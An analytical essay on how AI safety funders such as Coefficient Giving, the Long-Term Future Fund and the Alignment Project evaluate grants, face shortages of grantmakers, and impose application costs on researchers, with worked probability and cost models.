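A better test of judgement starts with a fixed set of grants, so that nobody can leave out the failures. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) did this for two of the fund's grant rounds. The fund supports AI safety and other work meant to benefit the long-term future. About two years after the grants, he briefly searched Google and two online forums for each grantee's results. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. This table gives his ratings for the rest.

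| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. They received 41% of the money, which is closer to the 30 to 40% success rate Sempere mentions in his discussion. Another six grants had very little information, so the success rate could be anywhere from 48%, if all six failed, to 74%, if all six succeeded. These six were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up some of these cases, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

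The ratings are rough. Sempere worked alone, mostly without contacting the grantees, and had to judge in 2021 what the fund could reasonably have expected when it made the grants. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 per video, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he acknowledged that its value probably depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, and he couldn't measure those effects. He rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's own account. Because the fund also paid for projects like this, its success rate covers more than safety research.

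Sempere also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do better. If this holds more widely, a funder could raise its success rate by waiting for applicants to prove themselves. But it would then favour people who can afford to work unpaid, and would miss groups like the students who started MATS.

### When a few grants matter most

Counting successes can be a misleading way to judge a funder if a few grants produce most of the value. 80,000 Hours suggests one big success could more than make up for a grantmaker's other grants, and Sempere thinks the fund's many disappointments may mean it took about the right amount of risk. But luck then has a very large effect on any funder's record.

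Suppose that each grant has a 2% chance of being one of these hits, and that grants succeed or fail independently. The chance that a funder making *n* grants has no hit is

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ.

If each grant independently had a 2% chance of an outstanding result, a funder with sound judgement who made 50 grants would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of getting none. For the 23 grants that Sempere rated, the chance would be 63%. A funder would need to make 149 grants to have a 95% chance of at least one outstanding result.

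Telling a good funder from a worse one is also difficult. Suppose a second funder is twice as good at picking, with a 4% chance of a hit per grant, and each funder makes 50 grants. The worse funder will have at least as many hits as the better one about 39% of the time. A donor who gave all of next year's money to the funder with the better record would often choose wrongly.

Large funders have the opposite problem, because they will nearly always have at least one success. If a funder makes 200 grants and each has a 2% chance of being a hit, it has a 98% chance of at least one hit. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, so a success like MATS is weak evidence that it chooses better than another funder would, unless we know how often other funders' grants do as well.

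Grants that rely on the same research idea, or on the same forecast of how AI will develop, tend to succeed or fail together. A funder with 50 such grants therefore has a higher chance of having no hits than the 36% calculated by assuming that grants are independent.

### What a funder could record

Funders can't eliminate this uncertainty, but they can learn much faster if they keep records when they make a decision. The most useful records are forecasts. Before approving a grant, a grantmaker could name a few outcomes that someone else can check later, each with a date and a probability. For the three researchers who want $500,000 to study how models behave under testing, she might give a 70% chance that they publish a result within a year and a 20% chance that an AI company uses their method within two.

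A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a grantmaker gives ten outcomes a 70% chance and seven happen, her score is 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. If she had given 90% to the seven that happened and 20% to the three that didn't, her score would be 0.019. Both sets of forecasts imply about seven successes, but only the second distinguishes the projects that succeed from those that don't, which is what a funder needs from a grantmaker.

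Twenty grants with two forecasts each would give a funder 40 results within a couple of years, while a single major success might take much longer to appear. But these forecasts mainly test whether a grantmaker can judge people and plans, since a project can meet every deadline without making AI any safer. A forecast that a company will use the research tests its value more directly, but takes longer to resolve.

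The scores reviewers write down before they talk are also worth keeping. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report describes a mix of independent voting and consensus discussion, which produces such scores. With Coefficient's single sign-off, there may be no second score to compare. Another grantmaker could provide one for a random tenth of proposals with little extra work.

Written reasons for a grant also help readers assess a funder's judgement, as long as they include the doubts. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, the manager most excited about each grant usually wrote its summary, so readers learn what its strongest supporter hoped for but not necessarily what worried the others. Open Philanthropy (2017) was more candid about its doubts when it gave $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group.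 It recalled making an earlier $500,000 grant despite strong reservations. It had not been convinced by MIRI's approach and had trouble judging the technical quality of its research. Later evaluators can check whether those doubts were justified.

What a funder can learn from the success of a project it rejected depends on why it rejected the project. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that plausibly met its bar, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them. If one of these projects later succeeds, that suggests the funder needs more staff, but it learns about its judgement only when a project it examined carefully and judged weak succeeds. lukeprog gives other reasons why a good organisation may need money, including that it wants a wider range of donors or is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal. One reader suggested that Coefficient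 tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. Otherwise, another funder may mistake a lack of staff time for a negative verdict.

Finally, a funder can ask the applicants it rejected just below the funding line what they did next. Suppose it contacts 20 of them after a year and finds that 12 did the project anyway with someone else's money. Then its grants to similar applicants just above the line probably made the difference in only about eight cases out of 20. Its strongest applicants might have found it even easier to get money elsewhere. A short email is enough to collect this information, which is more direct evidence of the grants' counterfactual effect than another success story.

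### Who evaluates past grants?

According to lukeprog, Coefficient learns from what its grants achieve and from information about grantees that only funders can get. This information may well be better than what Sempere could find online, but outsiders can't check Coefficient's conclusions or learn from them. Coefficient also had a research team that spent part of its time on better methods for evaluating grants. In a comment about the team's closure, Bernard explained that the leaders of Coefficient's work on catastrophic risks did not think the team was on track to answer their most important questions, or that its work was more valuable than what its staff could otherwise be doing.

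Poor feedback matters more as grants get larger. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. They include its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations. An hour spent writing forecasts would add almost nothing to the cost of a grant this size.

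Kidd would prefer evaluations by an independent team to those by grantmakers or the organisations themselves. He thinks the team would need people with serious expertise in AI safety strategy, not just data analysts, and funders are already struggling to hire such people. Sempere's review shows that one person can do a useful evaluation without much help. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had done something similar. He shared his ratings of individual grantees privately with members of the fund, some of whom found them useful. He published only the totals and two examples, because a mistaken public rating could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

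## Are there too few grantmakers?

Forecasts, second opinions and outside evaluations all require time from people who can judge AI safety work, and several funders say they already have too few of these people. Hazell spent 20 minutes estimating the number of grantmakers worldwide and arrived at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents, or 70 to 90 if he also counts programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring jobs. If funders give the roughly $1.85 billion they expect to in 2026, 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers will have to allocate an average of $31 million to $62 million each.

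Hazell also reports that Coefficient's programme staff for catastrophic risks doubled from 2019 to 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025. That is growth of 26% to 31% a year, about half the rate at which AI safety funding has grown since 2017.

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the team Hazell worked on and posts as lukeprog, made the strongest version of the claim in May 2026. He wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually stays in an account another year. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, Coefficient often leaves the job unfilled because it has nobody else it considers good enough.

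Money granted a year late still does some good, so leaving a post empty does less harm than these figures suggest. If a dollar granted this year does 10% more good than a dollar granted next year, delaying $30 million by a year is as bad as losing about $3 million. This is still far more than a grantmaker's salary, and the loss from delay could exceed 10% if AI is changing so fast that some projects are only useful now. Hazell adds that donors give more when they trust someone to find good uses for their money, so a new grantmaker might also increase the total donated.

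Much of the evidence for a shortage comes from people who are hiring. Muehlhauser's post and OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources*, which describes a small team with many workstreams, are both job advertisements. Hazell was about to join Astralis, which he listed among the funders that readers might apply to. These people know the work well, but they have a reason to make it sound important. Cases where funders have given something up for lack of staff are stronger evidence.

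### Why Coefficient closed an open call

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited work on laws, company policies and international agreements that could reduce catastrophic risks. Applicants spent up to an hour on an expression of interest, and those who passed spent another two to six hours on a full proposal. Coefficient closed the call on 25 January 2026 so that its staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps. Muehlhauser says he would rather have had enough staff to do this and keep the call open.

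Active grantmaking takes more time because the grantmaker does work that an applicant would otherwise do, such as choosing a problem, writing a plan and finding someone to lead it. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists gaps for which Coefficient had received no promising applications, including software that stops thieves from copying a company's models, ways to verify international AI treaties, and policy work in neglected countries. Coefficient wanted to hire recruiters just to look for founders, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral.

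All this work can end without a grant. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes a grantmaker who pitches a project to someone, persuades them to apply, and realises while reading the application that the applicant is the wrong person. The grantmaker has then spent weeks on it and has to disappoint someone who applied only because they were persuaded to. Hazell found active grantmaking some of the most rewarding work in the job but also some of the hardest, because the tasks are often vague.

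According to its *Grantmaking* page, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI has a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to distribute, but can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. The notice was still there in June 2026, and there is no sign of the public calls that FAR.AI promised "soon".

FAR.AI's restriction is fairly clear evidence of a shortage. Coefficient's decision is harder to interpret, because it also reflects a belief that staff-created projects are better than those that arrive by application. If that belief is wrong, Coefficient could ease its shortage by reopening the call.

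### Could funders spend more with the staff they have?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), replied to lukeprog that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF's temporary evaluators spend a month or two on a round and move millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that Coefficient could copy their method if it works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

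Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may be able to use more money well and still fall below Coefficient's funding bar, and that his staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months. He also knew of private information that made him doubt some of SFF's choices. New hires on his team would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, not on proposals like the ones SFF receives.

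This reply answers part of Alexander's objection but also weakens the original claim. Coefficient could give the money it is holding to good organisations today, but it is waiting because it expects to find something better. The loss from an empty post is therefore only the difference in how much good the money would do in the two cases. That difference may be large, but it depends on how good the later projects turn out to be, and Muehlhauser gives no figures for them.

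Marcus Abramovitch projected that about 1,400 people would work on AI safety in 2026 and put the number of grantmakers at 50, which gives 28 workers for each grantmaker. If organisations average ten people, each grantmaker looks after fewer than three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, and renewing a grant to an established group such as Redwood should be quick.

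A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as cb replied that 1,400 is probably too low, and that it would be more relevant to count the people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Renewals can also take time for good reasons. For example, one of cb's colleagues worked closely with a grantee, Heron AI Security, on a shortlist of urgent problems in information security. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and said that if there were one grantmaker for every researcher, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do research instead.

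He is right that the ratio matters at the extremes, but it is a weak test at 28 to 1. With 1,400 workers, Hazell's range of 30 to 60 grantmakers gives a ratio anywhere from 23 to 1 to 47 to 1. More importantly, a funder can't tell from the ratio what one more grantmaker would achieve. A new grantmaker who persuades ten good engineers to enter the field is useful even if it already has many grantmakers, but would add little by reading the same renewals as a colleague.

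### Is the shortage one of applicants?

Muehlhauser said Coefficient had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. A commenter later pasted what appears to be a rejection email from this hiring round, which listed over 1,500 applications. The commenter took this as proof that there was no shortage.

We can't settle this from the number of applications alone, since many applicants may have been unsuitable. But even if only 1% could do the job, that would be 15 people, enough to increase the number of grantmakers worldwide by a quarter to a half. According to the email, candidates had stood out for earlier involvement in the field, good ideas for projects, and clear reasoning about uncertainty in a short assignment; it did not list experience as a grantmaker.

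Coefficient's staff say the harder problem is finding people to supervise new grantmakers. Muehlhauser has hired several people straight from university who directed large sums within 18 months, though a reader noted that they had all been to Harvard or Oxford. He can take on only so many before he needs more experienced managers. Hazell says a manager can review a researcher's paper before publication, but can't easily check a new grantmaker's judgement of an applicant without repeating much of the work. Funders are therefore slow to give new staff full authority. Hazell also thinks Coefficient has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

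The shortage looks real, but it seems to be a shortage of experienced people who can choose and train new grantmakers. Plenty of people seem to want the job. Recruiting more beginners won't help much unless funders also free up managers or give beginners decisions small enough to need little supervision.

### Does active grantmaking work?

Aaron Scher asked when more grantmakers would help. With many strong applicants and plenty of money, a funder could fund most of the applicants without much staff. He thinks AI safety has plenty of money but few strong applicants, so extra people to read proposals would have little to do. The case for hiring then depends on whether grantmakers can create good projects themselves. Scher said he had seen no evidence to justify confidence in this, and that his own experience suggested it was very hard.

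At least one funder has had the problem he describes. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, awarded less than half of its 2024 grant budget. Its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* attributes this to not attracting enough good proposals. Some applicants it rejected with encouragement and feedback never resubmitted. More reviewers would not have fixed this, but someone who helped those applicants revise their plans might have.

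Muehlhauser reports "strong success" with active grantmaking, including several large new organisations whose founders came from outside his team's network. Outsiders can't compare these successes with the attempts that failed. Coefficient could largely answer Scher by publishing how many projects it has tried to start, how many found a founder, how many staff hours each took, and what the organisations had achieved two years later. It could omit the names of people who declined. Until a funder publishes figures like these, there is a good case for hiring more grantmakers to clear a backlog of proposals, but a weaker one for hiring many more to create projects.

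### When is an investigation worth the time?

A reader called Buhl suggested that Coefficient could investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders had already lowered their standards of investigation over the past year. How thoroughly they should investigate depends on the size of the grant and on what else the grantmaker could do with the time.

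A grantmaker who receives a proposal can fund it at once, reject it at once or investigate. Let *p* be the probability that the project is good. If it is good, funding it produces a net gain *G*, which is its benefits minus the cost of the grant. If it is bad, funding it produces a loss *L*, which is the cost of the grant plus any harm the project does. An investigation takes *h* hours, each worth *w*. The grantmaker may still make mistakes, so let *a* be the probability that she approves a good project after investigating and *b* the probability that she approves a bad one. The expected value of each choice is:

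- **Fund at once:** *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- **Reject at once:** 0
- **Investigate:** *paG* − (1 − *p*)*bL* − *hw*

She should choose whichever is highest. The examples below use invented numbers. A good project has benefits worth twice its cost, so *G* equals the size of the grant, and a bad one achieves nothing. The project has a 60% chance of being good. After investigating, the grantmaker approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. Her time is worth $1,500 an hour, which is the $3 million annual cost of an empty post divided by 2,000 working hours. She needs 10 hours for a $30,000 grant and 100 hours for a $3 million one. In the middle column, a bad project also does $90,000 of harm, for example by publishing a method that helps attackers.

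| | $30,000 grant | $30,000 grant that could do harm | $3 million grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund at once | **$6,000** | −$30,000 | $600,000 |
| Reject at once | $0 | **$0** | $0 |
| Investigate | −$1,200 | −$8,400 | **$1,230,000** |

For the $3 million grant, investigating is worth about twice as much as funding at once, and would still be better if it took 500 hours. For the harmless $30,000 grant, the ten hours the grantmaker would spend investigating are worth more than the losses they would prevent. She should fund it at once unless she can evaluate it just as accurately in less than about five hours. If the small grant could cause harm several times its size, she should reject it unless a short check can rule out the danger, because a full investigation would take too much time for such a small project.

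Whether she should investigate depends heavily on the value of her time. If an hour were worth only $150, investigating the harmless $30,000 grant would be worth $12,300, more than double the value of funding it at once. So funders who believe grantmakers are very scarce should investigate small, safe proposals less than they would if staff were easy to find.

Funding small grants quickly will attract more weak proposals if applicants learn that nobody checks them. If the share of good proposals fell from 60% to 40%, funding each $30,000 proposal immediately would lose $6,000 on average. A funder could watch for this by investigating a random tenth of its quick grants after paying them.

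A commenter called Jay K pointed out that legal risk and administration rise with the number of grants, not their size. In the example, four hours of paperwork by a grantmaker would wipe out the $6,000 gain. That is a good reason for operations staff to do the paperwork, and for large funders to leave the smallest grants to others. In its governance call, Coefficient usually started new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year and encouraged smaller projects to try other funders first.

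### Adding capacity

Part-time evaluators are the quickest way to get more expert judgement, because many researchers will read proposals for a few weeks but don't want to leave their jobs. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call for projects that mostly need $30,000 to $100,000, has staff screen proposals first and send the strong ones to technical advisers, so specialists don't waste time on obvious rejections. But the review takes about three months, which is long for a grant this small. A funder also has to select part-timers and check their judgement, and gets fewer hours of work from each one than from a full-time evaluator.

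Beginners could learn by making grants small enough that a mistake loses little money. Peter Slattery, commenting on lukeprog's post, suggested that people start with very small grants or part-time work and get a larger budget if they do well. He would include proven forecasters and strong candidates whom Coefficient narrowly rejected. This resembles regranting, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to grant as they see fit. It would address the shortage of managers, because a funder could let 20 beginners each make a $30,000 grant, for $600,000 in total, and see whose forecasts about their grantees came true. Kim is also developing an introductory course in AI safety grantmaking with BlueDot.

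Kim's main proposal is to separate the choice of project from the choice of person. A normal application requires one person to know what the field needs, design a project, and run it. Someone who is good at spotting gaps may be a poor manager, or may already have an important job. Kim would have specialists write project plans and then invite people to apply to run them. The grantmaker would only have to judge whether an applicant could carry out a plan that others had already checked.

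The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, does part of this through the Launch Sequence. IFP accepts pitches of 200 to 400 words, including from people who don't want to lead the project. It pays $1,000 for an idea that another author turns into a published plan, and pays the plan's author $10,000. IFP's staff and outside experts help the author develop the plan over 8 to 14 weeks. IFP then looks for funders and, if necessary, someone to lead the project.

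IFP says that one of its first 16 plans, published in 2025, inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation, and that another led to a philanthropic fund that will buy technical documents from biotech companies. But the people IFP names as building the projects usually wrote the plans themselves. Herbie Bradley, for instance, wrote a plan to remove a common type of security flaw from open-source software and then won grants to explore starting a non-profit to do it. These cases suggest that help with planning is useful, but they don't show that a stranger can successfully take over someone else's plan. Progress has also been slow. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) now lists 17 plans for science and security, and the only one published since the new call opened in January 2026 is about delivering medicines to the right cells.

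Atlas Computing, a non-profit, wants to make finding and planning projects a full-time job. Its *Field Strategist* advertises three to seven posts at about $140,000 to $200,000 a year. A strategist starts from a risk, works out who is involved and what a new organisation should achieve, finds its first funders, and then recruits an experienced professional to run it. Atlas thinks most such organisations don't need a brilliant young risk-taker. Seven strategists at the top salary would cost about $1.4 million a year, so starting one or two good organisations could justify that expense. In February 2026, however, *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2026) reported that Atlas was still recruiting and raising money for this plan.

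Handing over a plan is difficult because founders want to change it. Buhl, who has worked on starting new organisations, finds it hard to convey a vision to someone else and to find a talented person who isn't already doing something as good. Coefficient reshapes its projects around the strengths and views of the founders it recruits. A grantmaker would therefore have to judge the project again once she knew who would run it, though she would start from a much better plan.

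The charity incubator AIM has the most experience with this model. *Introducing our newest charity recommendations* reports that its two-month programme, which gives founders a researched idea, a partner and up to $200,000 in seed funding, has started more than 50 charities. Most of them work in fields other than AI safety, where it is easier to say in advance what a charity should do. *Want to start a Philanthropic Organization?* announces a round for people who want to found grantmaking and other philanthropic organisations, including people who don't yet have their own idea. If some of these founders choose AI safety, they could add grantmakers who don't need a manager at Coefficient.

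## What do low success rates cost?

Applicants spend far more time on most grant competitions than the people who judge them. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor et al., 2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two British research funders and estimated that applicants bear 89% of the cost. If a funder rejects most applicants, a call meant to produce safety research can use up a lot of researchers' time.

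### Success rates in AI safety calls

A success rate is the number of applications funded divided by the number received. The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund have each published both numbers.

The Alignment Project, the pooled fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), selects proposals in two stages. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first send an expression of interest (EOI) with up to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on what they will deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. They also list up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. UK AISI shortlists the EOIs that look relevant, feasible, new, useful in practice and within the team's abilities. Each shortlisted applicant then spends four weeks improving the plan with a "Research Sponsor", an expert assigned by UK AISI, and submits a full application. A panel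 that excludes the Research Sponsors assesses the application, and each of the fund's backers may also score it by its own criteria.

UK AISI's first funding round closed in September 2025. The institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

The AI Safety Fund is smaller. AI developers and philanthropic donors set it up in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, now runs it. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth over $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals.

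For comparison, the table also includes four rounds of small grants from the Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation (AusHSI). *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* follows them from first application to award.

| Call | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Share of applications funded | Share of shortlist funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025 | over 800 | 101 | 60 | at most 7.5% | 59% |
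| AI Safety Fund, calls from late 2024 | over 100 | not published | 11 | under 11% | unknown |
| AusHSI, 2012–13 | 304 | 104 | 21 | 7% | 20% |

The AI Safety Fund's higher success rate doesn't mean its grants were easier to win than the Alignment Project's. The Forum doesn't say whether its 100 proposals were short first-stage forms or full applications, and its figure pools several calls on different topics. Success rates depend heavily on the stage at which applications are counted. AusHSI's 21 awards were 7% of the applications it received, 9% of the eligible ones, 20% of the shortlist and 53% of the applicants it interviewed.

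It is hard to set a minimum acceptable success rate when the rate depends on what counts as an application. The head of the Estonian Research Council says that something has to change if success falls below 15%, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. The Alignment Project's rate is half that if you count expressions of interest and four times that if you count full applications.

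When UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it expected to open the next round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to run other academic grant programmes. Unsuccessful applicants can usually recover some of their effort by revising and resubmitting their proposals, but the roughly 740 whom UK AISI rejected now have to adapt theirs for another funder.

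### What a low rate can mean

Suppose three funders each receive 800 proposals and fund 60. At the first, all 800 are strong, so more money would pay for a lot of good research. At the second, the 740 rejected proposals are off-topic because the funder never explained what it wanted. It needs a clearer call, and more money would be wasted. At the third, the application form takes only 20 minutes, so 740 people with little chance apply anyway, and hardly anyone loses much time.

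The Alignment Project probably received both weak and fundable applications. It told researchers who were unsure whether their work was in scope to apply anyway, and it sought people from fields that had never considered alignment. Some applications from these outsiders will miss the point. But 59% of the shortlist won funding, which suggests that most of the plans that got expert help were good enough.

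The success rate also depends on how much money is available. The fund launched with £15 million and ended with £27 million, an average of about £450,000 for each of its 60 projects. With the same applicants but only the original £15 million, it could have funded about 33 projects at that average, for a success rate of about 4%. A funder can also reject applicants without being short of money. The Cooperative AI Foundation rejected applicants in 2024 and still had money left over.

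A funder could clear up much of this by publishing how many applications it received at each stage, how many were off-topic, and how many more it would have funded with twice the money.

### How long applications take

The best-known measurement of time spent on proposals covers applicants to Australia's main medical research funder, the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC). Herbert, Barnett and colleagues surveyed researchers shortly after the 2012 deadline, before anyone knew the results (*On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, 2013). A proposal took an average of 34 working days, counting the whole team's time. All 3,727 proposals together took about 550 working years and AU$66 million in salaries, equal to 14% of the available grant money. The NHMRC funded 731 proposals, so researchers spent about 173 working days per award.

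Applicants who spent longer on their proposals were no more likely to win. Researchers' rankings of their own proposals didn't predict the results either. In 92 of the 174 pairs where a researcher had one success and one failure, the researcher had ranked the winning proposal lower. The proposals were 80 to 120 pages long, but only nine of those pages contained the main scientific case. Herbert and colleagues relied on what 285 volunteers remembered, but similar surveys also found that applying is slow. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) found that an average federal proposal took American astronomers and psychologists 171 hours, 116 from the lead researcher and 55 from colleagues. It also found no link between time spent and success.

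Pollitt and colleagues turn these costs into a share of the money awarded. An average British application cost £24,445, including review, and asked for £849,030, so it cost 2.9% of the amount requested. Because only 23% of applications succeeded, each award also has to cover the cost of the failures:

cost as a share of awards = (cost per application ÷ size of grant) ÷ success rate.

This gives 2.9% ÷ 0.23, or about 13%. If applications like these had a success rate of 7.5%, the share would be 38%.

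These figures are rough, because only 11% of the people surveyed replied. They also leave out what applicants gain from applying. In the same survey, 85% of applicants said applying helped them form new collaborations, and 80% said it improved their thinking. Someone who has never worked on AI safety might learn a lot from writing a proposal, particularly with a Research Sponsor to help, but few people would learn much from writing a data management plan for a project that doesn't go ahead.

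### When effort cancels out the awards

Competition can also make applicants spend more time than the form requires. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2018) models this with many researchers who each have one project idea. The funder can't observe a project's scientific value, *v*, so it ranks written proposals by their strength, *x*, and funds the strongest.

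A researcher who wins gains *v* and perhaps a private reward, *v*₀, such as prestige or promotion. Writing the proposal costs her *c*(*v*, *x*), the value of the research she could have done in that time. She recovers a share *k* of this because writing sharpens her ideas. If a proposal of strength *x* wins with probability η(*x*), she chooses the *x* that maximises

(*v*₀ + *v*) η(*x*) − (1 − *k*) *c*(*v*, *x*).

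The model assumes that a strong proposal is easier to write when the idea is good. This makes the competition useful to the funder, since researchers with poor ideas find it too much work to write equally strong proposals.

Now suppose that reviewers rank proposals perfectly. The researcher whose project is only just good enough to win has to write a proposal so strong that the effort uses up everything the grant is worth to her. If she put in less, someone with a slightly worse project could work a little harder and overtake her. The other winners have to write equally strong proposals, but this takes them less effort because their ideas are better. Researchers whose projects are worse than hers don't apply.

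When the funder can support fewer people, the winner with the weakest project has a better project than before and is willing to work harder for the grant. Every other winner then has to work harder too. The table shows this effect using Gross and Bergstrom's example numbers. Projects are worth between 0.25 and 1, weak ones are the most common, and researchers recover a third of their effort. In the last column, winning also brings a private reward of 0.25.

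| Share of all researchers funded | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per award | Net gain | Net gain with a private reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 7.5% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.10 |

As competition gets harder, the funded projects get better, but the effort needed to win rises faster. When 7.5% of proposals are funded, writing proposals takes up 85% of the value of the research that the grants pay for. As the share funded approaches zero, writing proposals takes up all of that value. If researchers gain personally from winning a grant, they will compete even when competing reduces the total amount of science. The funder would then do better to give the money to researchers at random.

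Gross and Bergstrom chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so 85% is not an estimate for the Alignment Project. The first column counts everyone who might apply, so it differs from the usual success rate. With perfect reviewers, people who would lose don't apply. Real reviewers make mistakes, which encourages more people to apply but also limits the wasted effort, because applicants gain little from perfecting an excellent proposal if the panel can't tell it from a very good one. Applicants who don't realise how much luck is involved will still put in too much work.

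The model fits quite well with the finding that applicants who spend more time on their proposals are no more likely to win. If good ideas are easier to write up, the best applicants can win with less work than weaker ones. Comparing applicants will then show no benefit from effort, even though any one of them might lose by stopping early.

In the model, a shorter form also may not save time, because applicants will spend the hours they save polishing what remains. Something like this happened in Australia, where the NHMRC halved the length of its application but the total time researchers spent applying rose from 574 working years in 2012 to 614 in 2014, according to Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015). Gross and Bergstrom report that two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short preliminary stage in 2012, found that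 it barely reduced the total workload, and later dropped it.

AI safety funders have some protection from this race. If a grantmaker is going to interview applicants and help rewrite their plans anyway, applicants gain less from polishing the first version. The model also describes long-running competitions where people have learned how hard they need to work, so it may not fit the Alignment Project, which has had only one round. But an independent researcher whose rent depends on a grant gains a lot personally from winning, and may put far more work into the application than the project justifies.

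### What a short first stage saves

Let *N* people spend *e* hours each on an EOI, and let *S* of them spend another *f* hours on a full application. If the funder makes *A* awards, applicants spend

(*Ne* + *Sf*) / *A*

hours per award. Suppose that a full application to the Alignment Project takes 60 hours and an EOI takes eight. If all 800 applicants had written full applications, they would have spent 48,000 hours, or 800 per award. With two stages they spent 6,400 hours on EOIs and 6,060 on full applications, or about 208 per award. The difference is more than 20 working years.

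These hours are assumptions, and 60 hours for a full application may be too low for academics used to federal grants. If a full application took 171 hours, applicants would spend 2,280 hours per award with one stage and 395 with two. If the forms had been as short as those in Coefficient's AI governance call, at one hour for the EOI and six for the full proposal, the Alignment Project's 800 applicants would have spent about 23 hours per award.

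A first stage saves applicants a lot of time only if it is quick and rejects most of them. Herbert and colleagues consider an expression of interest (EOI) that takes a quarter as long to write as a full proposal and eliminates 30% of applicants. If the other 70% then start from scratch, the total writing time is 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95 of what it would be without the EOI, a saving of 5%. If they can reuse everything they wrote, the saving is 22.5%. A funder should therefore ask for text in the EOI that applicants can paste into the full application.

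A short form also attracts more people. If a 60-hour application had put off three-quarters of the Alignment Project's applicants, the remaining 200 would together have spent 200 hours per award, slightly less than under the two-stage process, and 30% would have succeeded. But the people put off might have included mathematicians and economists who had never applied for an AI safety grant, and the fund particularly wanted them.

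Open Philanthropy did the most to make applying easy. In 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which started with a 300-word expression of interest. It aimed to reply within two weeks and decide within about two months. Small grants would usually require only some more information and a short video call. The call was partly a test of demand, so Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money. A low success rate in a call like this would be weak evidence of how hard it is for a serious applicant to win a grant.

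Open Philanthropy also listed 21 research areas, with a star next to its favourite topics and a dagger next to those where applicants would find it hardest to persuade. Adding these marks takes the funder almost no effort, and it can save a researcher from spending a week on a proposal that has little chance of being funded.

A 300-word EOI gives the funder very little to judge, and if the funder rejects a good project at this stage, even a careful second stage can't recover it. Short forms also take more of the grantmakers' time. If two people each spend half an hour on every EOI, 800 EOIs take 800 hours. This is much less time than the applicants spend, but grantmakers' hours are harder to spare.

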